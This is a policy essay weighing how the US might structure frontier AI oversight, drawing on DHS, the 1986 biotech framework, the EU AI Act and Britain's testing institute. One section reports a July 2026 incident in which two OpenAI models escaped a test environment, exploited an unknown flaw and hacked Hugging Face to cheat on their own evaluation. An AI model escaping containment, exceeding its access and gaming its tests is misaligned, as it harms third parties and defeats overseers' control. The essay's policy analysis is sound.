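Government testing is easier to defend while there are few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that at this scale the government could be faster and more independent than private assessors, who would have to build an industry from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly recommended that the government do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market developed.

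The most serious objection is that Commerce exists largely to help American business. A secretary who wants American models sold around the world would have to decide whether to stop one. The July bill would let that secretary ignore both the under secretary and the assessor. A later president could appoint people who never found a risk imminent, without changing the law.

Staffing is the other weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require the center to evaluate every frontier model before release but would not let it block any. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The strength of this check depends on the center's ability to keep up with new models, and Congress or a secretary could weaken it by leaving the center understaffed.

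### The case for an independent commission

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so that the people judging reactors had no duty to promote nuclear power. An AI commission could likewise regulate AI without promoting it. Members from both parties with overlapping terms would probably change policy more slowly than a cabinet secretary would, and no department head could move the commission's staff to other work.

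A commission's independence is less secure in practice than in law. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. A commission would also take years to set up and staff, and the need for five members to agree on a decision makes it poorly suited to a crisis that lasts a weekend.

Many critics would add that a nuclear-style regulator would stop progress. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. People blame a safety regulator for an accident it allowed, but rarely for a useful plant that was never built, so it has good reason to keep asking for more evidence. The same habit could do more damage in AI, where a delay of six months can make a model obsolete. If American developers had to wait and foreign ones did not, the most capable models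 might come from countries with weaker safeguards.

Defenders of the idea can reply that regulation was only one cause of the nuclear industry's decline. Utilities began canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast and borrowing became expensive. Their last orders of that era came in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident led to much stricter rules. Defenders can also point out that having no AI regulator did not protect Anthropic, which lost two models for more than two weeks because of a letter with a doubtful legal basis.

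Neither reply fully solves the problem. In 2024 Congress passed a law telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors more efficiently, a sign that the delays were real. The objection is very strong against licensing AI in general, but much weaker if only a handful of models a year need a license. Congress could also set a deadline for each review. That would protect developers from endless delay, but an understaffed commission would then let models through without checking them properly.

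### The case for sector regulators with a coordinator

Most people will encounter AI through a doctor, a bank, an employer or a car, and the agencies that regulate these fields know what harm looks like in them. Many of these agencies' powers come from statutes, so those powers survived the revocation of Biden's order. Relying on these agencies also needs the least new law, and the president's Super Intelligence Force may recommend something like it.

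A coordinator would need more authority than the ones the White House has usually appointed. Congress could let the coordinator review agencies' AI budgets, set deadlines, and decide which agency leads when two claim the same case. It could also fund a shared pool of testers so that small regulators wouldn't have to build their own laboratories.

No agency has the power to keep a general-purpose model off the market on the grounds that it helps people make pathogens, and even a very good coordinator could not supply that power. Sector regulators are the obvious choice for overseeing uses of AI in one field, and none of the detailed bills would replace them. The dispute over an office or a commission is about regulating general-purpose models.

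### Congress's own division of labor

Congress has not settled which of its committees should handle AI. The House Science Committee approved the bill on the testing center. Under the FRONTIER Act, copies of emergency orders would go to House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce, and both Judiciary committees. If more committees claim a share of oversight as AI reaches their fields, a new regulator could end up like DHS, which answers to more than 90 committees and subcommittees.

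Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, Keith (2026) reported on September 29 in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea became part of the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland for the Senate leadership. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a select committee that would work alongside the existing committees and have "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up.

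Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. He told Hickenlooper that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The joint committee would hear from experts and develop bipartisan bills, while existing committees would get a stronger role in overseeing the industry. Van Hollen also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advice until 1995. A spokesperson for Schumer said the senator had been preparing an AI agenda for months with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests he would rely more on existing committees.

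Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, both objected to a new committee. Standing committees have staff who know the agencies and the law, and a new panel would need months to hire its own. It would also give a regulator one more committee to answer to unless the existing ones gave up authority, a problem that arose with the House Homeland Security Committee after 2005.

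Congress once consolidated its oversight of nuclear energy more completely. From 1946, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write bills for both chambers, which joint committees rarely can, and it dominated nuclear policy for three decades. Critics thought it had grown too close to the industry and the agency it oversaw, and Congress took away its powers in 1977. A single AI committee would give the regulator clearer instructions, but companies would have only one group of legislators to win over.

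### Where the plans stand before January 2027

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

| Plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, putting the testing center into law | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced as H.R. 9925; superseded for Trahan by the November revision |
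| FRONTIER Act, November version | Published by Trahan, who was still talking to Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Schiff |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025 |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in September |
| Khanna's independent agency | A proposal in outline |
| Select or joint committee | Under debate among Senate Democrats |

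The July FRONTIER Act had looked as if it might move sooner. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained during testing, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The rules were a response to the attacks on Hugging Face.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they cannot create a regulator alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. At least four Republicans would therefore have to agree. Trump would also have to agree, unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

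Meanwhile, the administration is adopting part of the bills' approach without a statute. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline will test whether there are enough qualified auditors before Congress has decided who should license them.

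## Where the homeland security comparison holds for AI and where it fails

The history of DHS is most useful for AI oversight where a problem came from how Congress and the White House work, since an AI regulator would answer to both. It is less useful where the problem came from merging 22 agencies or guarding a border.

### Problems an AI regulator would probably share

Congress passed the Homeland Security Act less than six months after Bush proposed the department, and the department then prepared mainly for the kind of attack that had led to its creation. New Orleans could not get money for flood rescue boats because the grants were for terrorism. AI policy in 2026 also followed the latest emergency. Anthropic's Mythos proved unusually good at finding software flaws, and two months later Trump signed an order under which models are reviewed only for their hacking ability. Members of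 Congress have drafted their AI bills more slowly and openly than Bush's aides drafted their plan, which should help. But a serious accident just before a vote could still lead Congress to narrow a law to that one danger.

Congressional committees have even more reason to keep jurisdiction over AI than they had with homeland security, because AI affects almost every subject they handle. A new AI office would have one advantage over DHS, which inherited the committees that already oversaw the Coast Guard and Customs. The office would have no existing committees, so Congress could assign it to one in each chamber from the start. The banking and health committees could still write their own AI laws.

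One mission could also crowd out the others at a single agency for all AI, as immigration enforcement did at DHS in 2025. The agency's head would have to weigh a model that might help someone make a pathogen against thousands of unfair loan refusals, and would probably favor whichever problem the president asked about. An office responsible only for frontier models would have fewer goals, so there would be less to crowd out. But within the Commerce Department, it would have to compete with the department's older work of promoting American companies.

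Richard Clarke, Tom Ridge and Biden's AI Council all had to align agencies whose budgets they did not control, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force does not control those budgets either. When an agency has to choose between a coordinator's request and its own priorities, it has good reason to follow whoever funds it. This is probably the safest lesson to apply to AI, because it has little to do with terrorism.

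### Differences in size, work and speed

An AI regulator would begin with perhaps a few hundred people, most of them new, so we can learn little about it from the difficulty of combining old agencies into DHS. A closer precedent is the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created in November 2001, before DHS existed. It hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in about a year, so the government can build an agency quickly when it has money and urgency. But screeners need only weeks of training. Few people can test a frontier model, and those who can may earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

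Most DHS employees do the department's work themselves, by searching bags, patrolling the border or rescuing people at sea. An AI regulator would mostly have to compel private companies to act, and it would depend on those companies for much of its information. The AI Now Institute argued that the FDA is strong because a company cannot market a new drug without its approval. AI has no equivalent approval requirement. Unlike the Border Patrol, an AI regulator might also depend on the companies it oversees for money. The institute pointed to this risk, citing an estimate that companies' fees paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work.

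DHS's small regulatory programs are a better guide to AI oversight than its border agencies. The Coast Guard issued fewer safety and environmental rules after it joined the department, and the chemical plant inspectors lost their legal authority when Congress let it expire. An AI regulator inside a large department could also end up issuing fewer rules or losing its authority, even if no one voted to abolish it.

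Speed is the other obvious difference. DHS was still on GAO's High-Risk List after 22 years. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary in favor of a dedicated agency, noted that OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. No reorganization can keep up with that. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stopped Anthropic's Fable in a day, without a reorganization, through a doubtful use of export controls. In an emergency, whether an official already has a clear legal power to act matters more than which department that official works in.

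### A technology without a field of its own

The government never settled what "homeland security" meant, but the agencies that joined DHS had fairly definite things to watch, such as goods, travelers and coastal waters. Two agencies could disagree about a ship that both could see. AI has no equivalent of a port of entry where regulators can inspect it, and the company that runs a model may not know what its customers are using it for.

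It is hard to say which companies belong to the AI industry. The AI Now Institute asked whether a regulator should cover every company that develops AI for its own use, which would make Walmart an AI company. A rule limited to companies that sell AI would miss powerful systems that developers keep for themselves. Many other companies buy a model and retrain it for their own purposes, which makes it unclear who is responsible for the result.

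One reply is that AI does not need a field of its own. A 2024 Council on Foreign Relations article argued that AI systems are just tools, and that one or more regulators already cover most of the areas where people could use them. On this view, AI no more needs its own regulator than spreadsheets do. The article accepted that some uses probably fall outside every agency's powers. The argument is convincing for a landing system or a loan formula, but it does not address dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use, such as a model that can break into computers while its developer is still testing it.

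A government can divide AI in at least four ways, and each leaves something out.

Dividing oversight **by sector of use** is the usual American approach, and it lets the rules differ from field to field. Brookings contrasted AI in a video game with AI that could threaten critical infrastructure, and few people would want the same rules for both. But sector regulators see a model only once it is used in their field, so a fault that appears once a year in each of ten industries may look to them like ten unrelated accidents.

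Oversight can be divided by model, with one body overseeing certain models whatever people do with them. This catches faults at their source, and it is practical while there are only about five frontier developers. The body needs a rule for choosing the models, usually a threshold for the computing power used in training. The AI Now Institute objected that the threshold in Biden's order was just above the largest model then in use, so it covered nothing on the market. It also argued that risk depends closely on where people use a system. A small model that unfairly refuses loans would never reach the threshold. Customers also retrain models or connect them to other software after release, so the original test results may no longer apply.

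Dividing oversight by hazard could give hacking to a cybersecurity agency and pathogens to health officials or the national laboratories. Each agency would then handle a danger it understands, and could use secret information about real attackers. But several agencies would need access to the same model, and they might ask its developer for different changes. More seriously, nobody would have a duty to look for hazards that had not been assigned. Some important hazards, such as a model acting against its developer's instructions, do not belong to any traditional agency.

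One way to divide AI oversight is by input, with a regulator controlling what developers need, especially advanced chips. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so they are the closest thing AI has to a port of entry. The Commerce Department already licenses some chip exports. A regulator with a register of large computing centers would know who could train a frontier model but very little about what the model could do, because the same chips can be used to forecast the weather or help design a weapon. Chip controls also do little to restrict the use of a finished model, which takes far less hardware to run than to train, and they become weaker if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

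An incident in July 2026 shows how much the division of AI oversight matters. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. The table shows where responsibility would fall if a government used only one way of dividing oversight.

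| Division | Who would be responsible | What that body would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| By sector of use | Nobody clearly, because the models were still in testing | Everything before the attack |
| By model | The body for frontier models | Little if it can inspect tests before release, otherwise most of it |
| By hazard | The cybersecurity agency | The weak test environment and the reason the models attacked |
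| By input | The chip regulator | Almost everything except who had the computing power |

Division by model works best here. It would work worst for a lender whose small, old program rejects people from certain neighborhoods, a problem a banking regulator could handle without knowing much about AI. No single division covers both cases, which is the main reason to combine a body for frontier models with sector regulators. But if a government divided AI by sector, model and hazard at once, three agencies could claim the same incident, and someone would have to decide which one leads.

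DHS could not avoid this kind of problem, but it could reduce it, because a single manager at a port can have authority over the goods, the travelers and the building. Putting every use of AI under one manager would mean moving parts of the FDA, the FAA, the banking agencies and many others into one body, which would separate their work on AI from their work on medicines, aircraft and banks.

### One flaw in three places

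In a hypothetical case, three companies have built the same general-purpose model into their products, and under unusual conditions the model treats a missing number as zero. A medical device that recommends drug doses treats a missing blood test result as zero and recommends too high a dose. A bank's software treats a missing income as no income and rejects a loan application. Software for a power grid treats a missing reading from a broken sensor as a sign that a line is idle and recommends sending more electricity through that line.

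If there were only sector regulators, they would learn of the flaw at very different speeds. Utilities have to report major disturbances to the Energy Department within hours. A device maker usually has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction. The bank might not notice the flaw, because refusing someone with no income looks normal. A rejected applicant can ask for the reason and complain, but an examiner might not find the pattern until the bank's next full examination, typically 12 to 18 months after the last one.

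Each regulator could then act in its own field. The FDA could order a recall of the device, and the banking regulator could make the bank review its refusals. Grid reliability standards bind utilities but generally not the companies that sell them software. None of these regulators would clearly have the power to make the developer repair the model for everyone, or a general duty to warn the others. The hospital, the bank and the utility could each blame their own data and never learn that they had the same problem.

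The developer might find the flaw before any regulator does and fix it for every customer within a day. That would be the best outcome for most customers, but the medical device would then contain a model that behaves differently from the one the FDA examined. If the developer kept quiet about the flaw, people who had already been refused loans would not know to apply again.

A single agency could compare reports from all three fields and order a repair. It could also act fast if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic, for example, shut off Fable and Mythos within five hours of Lutnick's letter. But a sudden shutdown could leave a hospital without its dosing software or a utility without its forecasts during a heat wave. To judge that risk, the agency would need its own doctors and power engineers, duplicating expertise that the sector regulators already have.

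In a layered design, a central body would confirm the flaw and order the repair, while the sector regulators would decide what to do until the repair was ready. For example, hospitals might enter missing results by hand, and the utility might switch to older software. This would work only if incident reports named the model and version inside each product, and if the central body could share confidential findings. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave sector regulators no right to see the unredacted reports.

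| | Sector regulators alone | Single agency | Layered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely first sign | A blackout or a patient's injury | The same, but reported to one place | The same, then passed to the central body |
| Who can order a repair to the model | Nobody clearly | The agency | The central body |
| Who can restrict each use | The regulator for that field | The agency | The regulator for that field |
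| Likely speed | Hours for the grid, weeks for the device, a year or more for loans | Hours or days once it recognizes the flaw | Hours or days if reports move quickly |
| Main weakness | Nobody connects the three failures | Little knowledge of hospitals and grids | It depends on handoffs |

How much a central body helps depends on how reliably those handoffs work. Suppose each of three regulators has a 50 percent chance of recognizing the flaw in its own field within a month, independently of the others. Without communication, that is also its chance of learning about the flaw. Now suppose a regulator that finds the flaw reports it to the central body, which then warns the rest, and each message gets through 90 percent of the time. The chance that any one regulator finds the flaw and its report gets through is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, so the central body hears from at least one of the other two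 with a probability of 1 − 0.55², or about 0.70. A given regulator's chance of finding the flaw or being warned about it is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.9, or about 81 percent. If only half the messages get through, that chance falls to 61 percent.

The regulator whose failures are hardest to see gains the most from the others' warnings. If the banking regulator has only a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw on its own and the other two still have 50 percent, the warnings raise its chance to 66 percent. A single agency with equally good staff in all three fields would reach 88 percent if each of its offices had a 50 percent chance and they always told one another what they found. The FBI's search for Khalid al-Mihdhar is a reason to doubt that they would.

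### The biotechnology framework of 1986

The United States has already divided oversight of a technology used in many fields. By the early 1980s, companies were using genetic engineering to develop medicines, crops and microbes, and wanted to test some of them outdoors. The Reagan administration decided to rely on existing laws. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gave two reasons that advocates of sector regulators now give for AI. Existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and a single law seemed impractical because the products had so many uses.

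Under the framework, a product's intended use determined which agency reviewed it. The FDA reviewed medicines and most foods, the Department of Agriculture reviewed plants and livestock vaccines, and the EPA reviewed microbes used as pesticides. One agency reviewed a product alone where possible, and the framework named a lead agency when several were involved. For example, the EPA led the review of a microbial pesticide, and the Department of Agriculture joined if the microbe could also be a plant pest.

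Early critics found both overlap and gaps. Fogelman pointed out that none of these laws was designed for biotechnology, and that applicants might choose the agency most likely to approve an experiment quickly.

The administration also set up a Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, with senior staff from five agencies. It had first proposed a board with powers to supervise and review, according to Hoffmann (1989), but the committee that replaced it could only coordinate. When the EPA proposed rules for engineered microbes, other agencies on the committee thought the rules covered too much and asked the White House budget office to block them, according to *A call for congressional action* (2025), a review of the framework's history. The committee failed for the same reason as the homeland security coordinator. It had no statutory authority to settle the dispute, and it had stopped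 working by 1989.

The agencies themselves did better. The review credits them with adapting their old laws to a wide range of products and coordinating very well in recent years. One of its authors works for Novonesis, a biotechnology company that could benefit from the lighter rules the review recommends, but praising the agencies does not obviously help the company.

Regulators were slow to adapt to gene editing, however. Scientists first used the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012. The Department of Agriculture finished a rule that covered gene-edited plants in 2020, the EPA followed in 2023 and the FDA in 2024. The Department of Agriculture's rule lost its force in December 2024 after a court decision. Existing regulators may therefore be no faster than a new agency. They already have staff and legal powers, but they may still need a decade to agree on how to use them.

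Some biotechnology products never fit the existing regulatory categories well. The old laws do not clearly cover a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow, while an engineered microbe for farms can fall under the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and two separate offices of the EPA. In 2017, the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* still treated it as an open question which agencies, if any, would regulate products outside the existing categories. In 2025, a commission created by Congress called the government's approach "piecemeal and uncoordinated," according to Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage*. The commission proposed a coordination office in the White House, and a bill introduced that April would create one.

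The framework has lasted 40 years, which is fairly good evidence that a government can divide oversight of a general technology by use. But an engineered plant or drug usually has one main use, and its maker often needs permission before selling it. A frontier model has thousands of uses as soon as it is released, and a flaw in it can affect them all. Gene drives resemble frontier models more closely than engineered crops do, and the framework works worst for them.

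### The European Union's layered system

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, the products that people use. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. A European AI Board with one member from each country advises and coordinates but cannot command the national authorities.

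The AI Office has much stronger powers than its American counterpart. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that it can also order a company to take a model off the market. Developers cannot opt out as they can from American testing.

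Staffing has not kept up with these powers. Stan reported that the model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety by the fall. National governments were slower still. They had to name their authorities and a single contact point by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

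The countries have also organized the work very differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus gave it to one commissioner and Finland to many existing agencies. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had named about 15 authorities. Ireland's approach keeps specialists in charge of their own fields, but a country of about five million people must then coordinate a lot of authorities.

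The July attack on Hugging Face was the first real test, but it happened a few days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Uuk's newsletter also cited a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the incident. A layered design with a strong central body can therefore still leave a gap if the law begins to apply too late in a model's development.

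The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. These were basic questions to be asking four months after the attack. An open letter argued that the most demanding duties still rested on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needed to be able to check them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

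The EU has also had to revise how it divides oversight between models and products. Amendments in 2026 gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many products built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both, which removes a handoff between regulators. But CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for financial institutions, law enforcement, the courts and products that already have their own safety laws. ChatGPT falls under two EU laws because the Commission also treats it as a very large search engine. Separate Commission teams handle these laws, and a researcher quoted by Uuk recommended that they connect their assessments of ChatGPT's risks.

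The flaw with missing numbers would test most of these arrangements. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components of critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. National authorities would handle the bank, the medical device and the grid, probably through different offices in each country, while the AI Office dealt with the model's developer. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's documentation, a route American companies lack. But this kind of flaw might not count as a "systemic" risk, and the strictest duties apply only to developers of models with such risks.

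Much of the lower layer is also not yet in force. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the rules for high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product. Until then, the loan software and the medical device remain mostly under older laws. The EU's experience so far is a fair test of how hard it is to build a layered system, but it is too early to judge how well one works.

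### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

Britain has kept the two layers but given the central one no power to compel regulators. In a 2023 policy paper, the government decided against a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within their own fields. It did not put the principles into law. In early 2024 it asked more than a dozen regulators to publish their plans by the end of April, and offered £10 million to help regulators build their skills.

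The UK government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models and studies their dangers, but it is not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement, and it cannot stop a release. In July 2024, ministers promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but they had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

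If the imaginary flaw appeared in Britain, the medicines regulator would deal with the device, the Financial Conduct Authority with the loans and the energy regulator, Ofgem, with the grid. The institute might well find the cause faster than any of them, since testing models is its main work. It could then warn the regulators, but it could not order the developer to fix the model. Britain also has a four-member forum where regulators coordinate their work on digital technology, but of these three regulators, only the Financial Conduct Authority belongs to it.

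Britain and the EU have nearly opposite weaknesses. The British institute has more money and experience than most governments' testers, but developers can refuse to let it test their models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine developers that refuse, but it has only a few dozen people to examine what it receives. The American center had neither the legal powers nor the money in late 2026.
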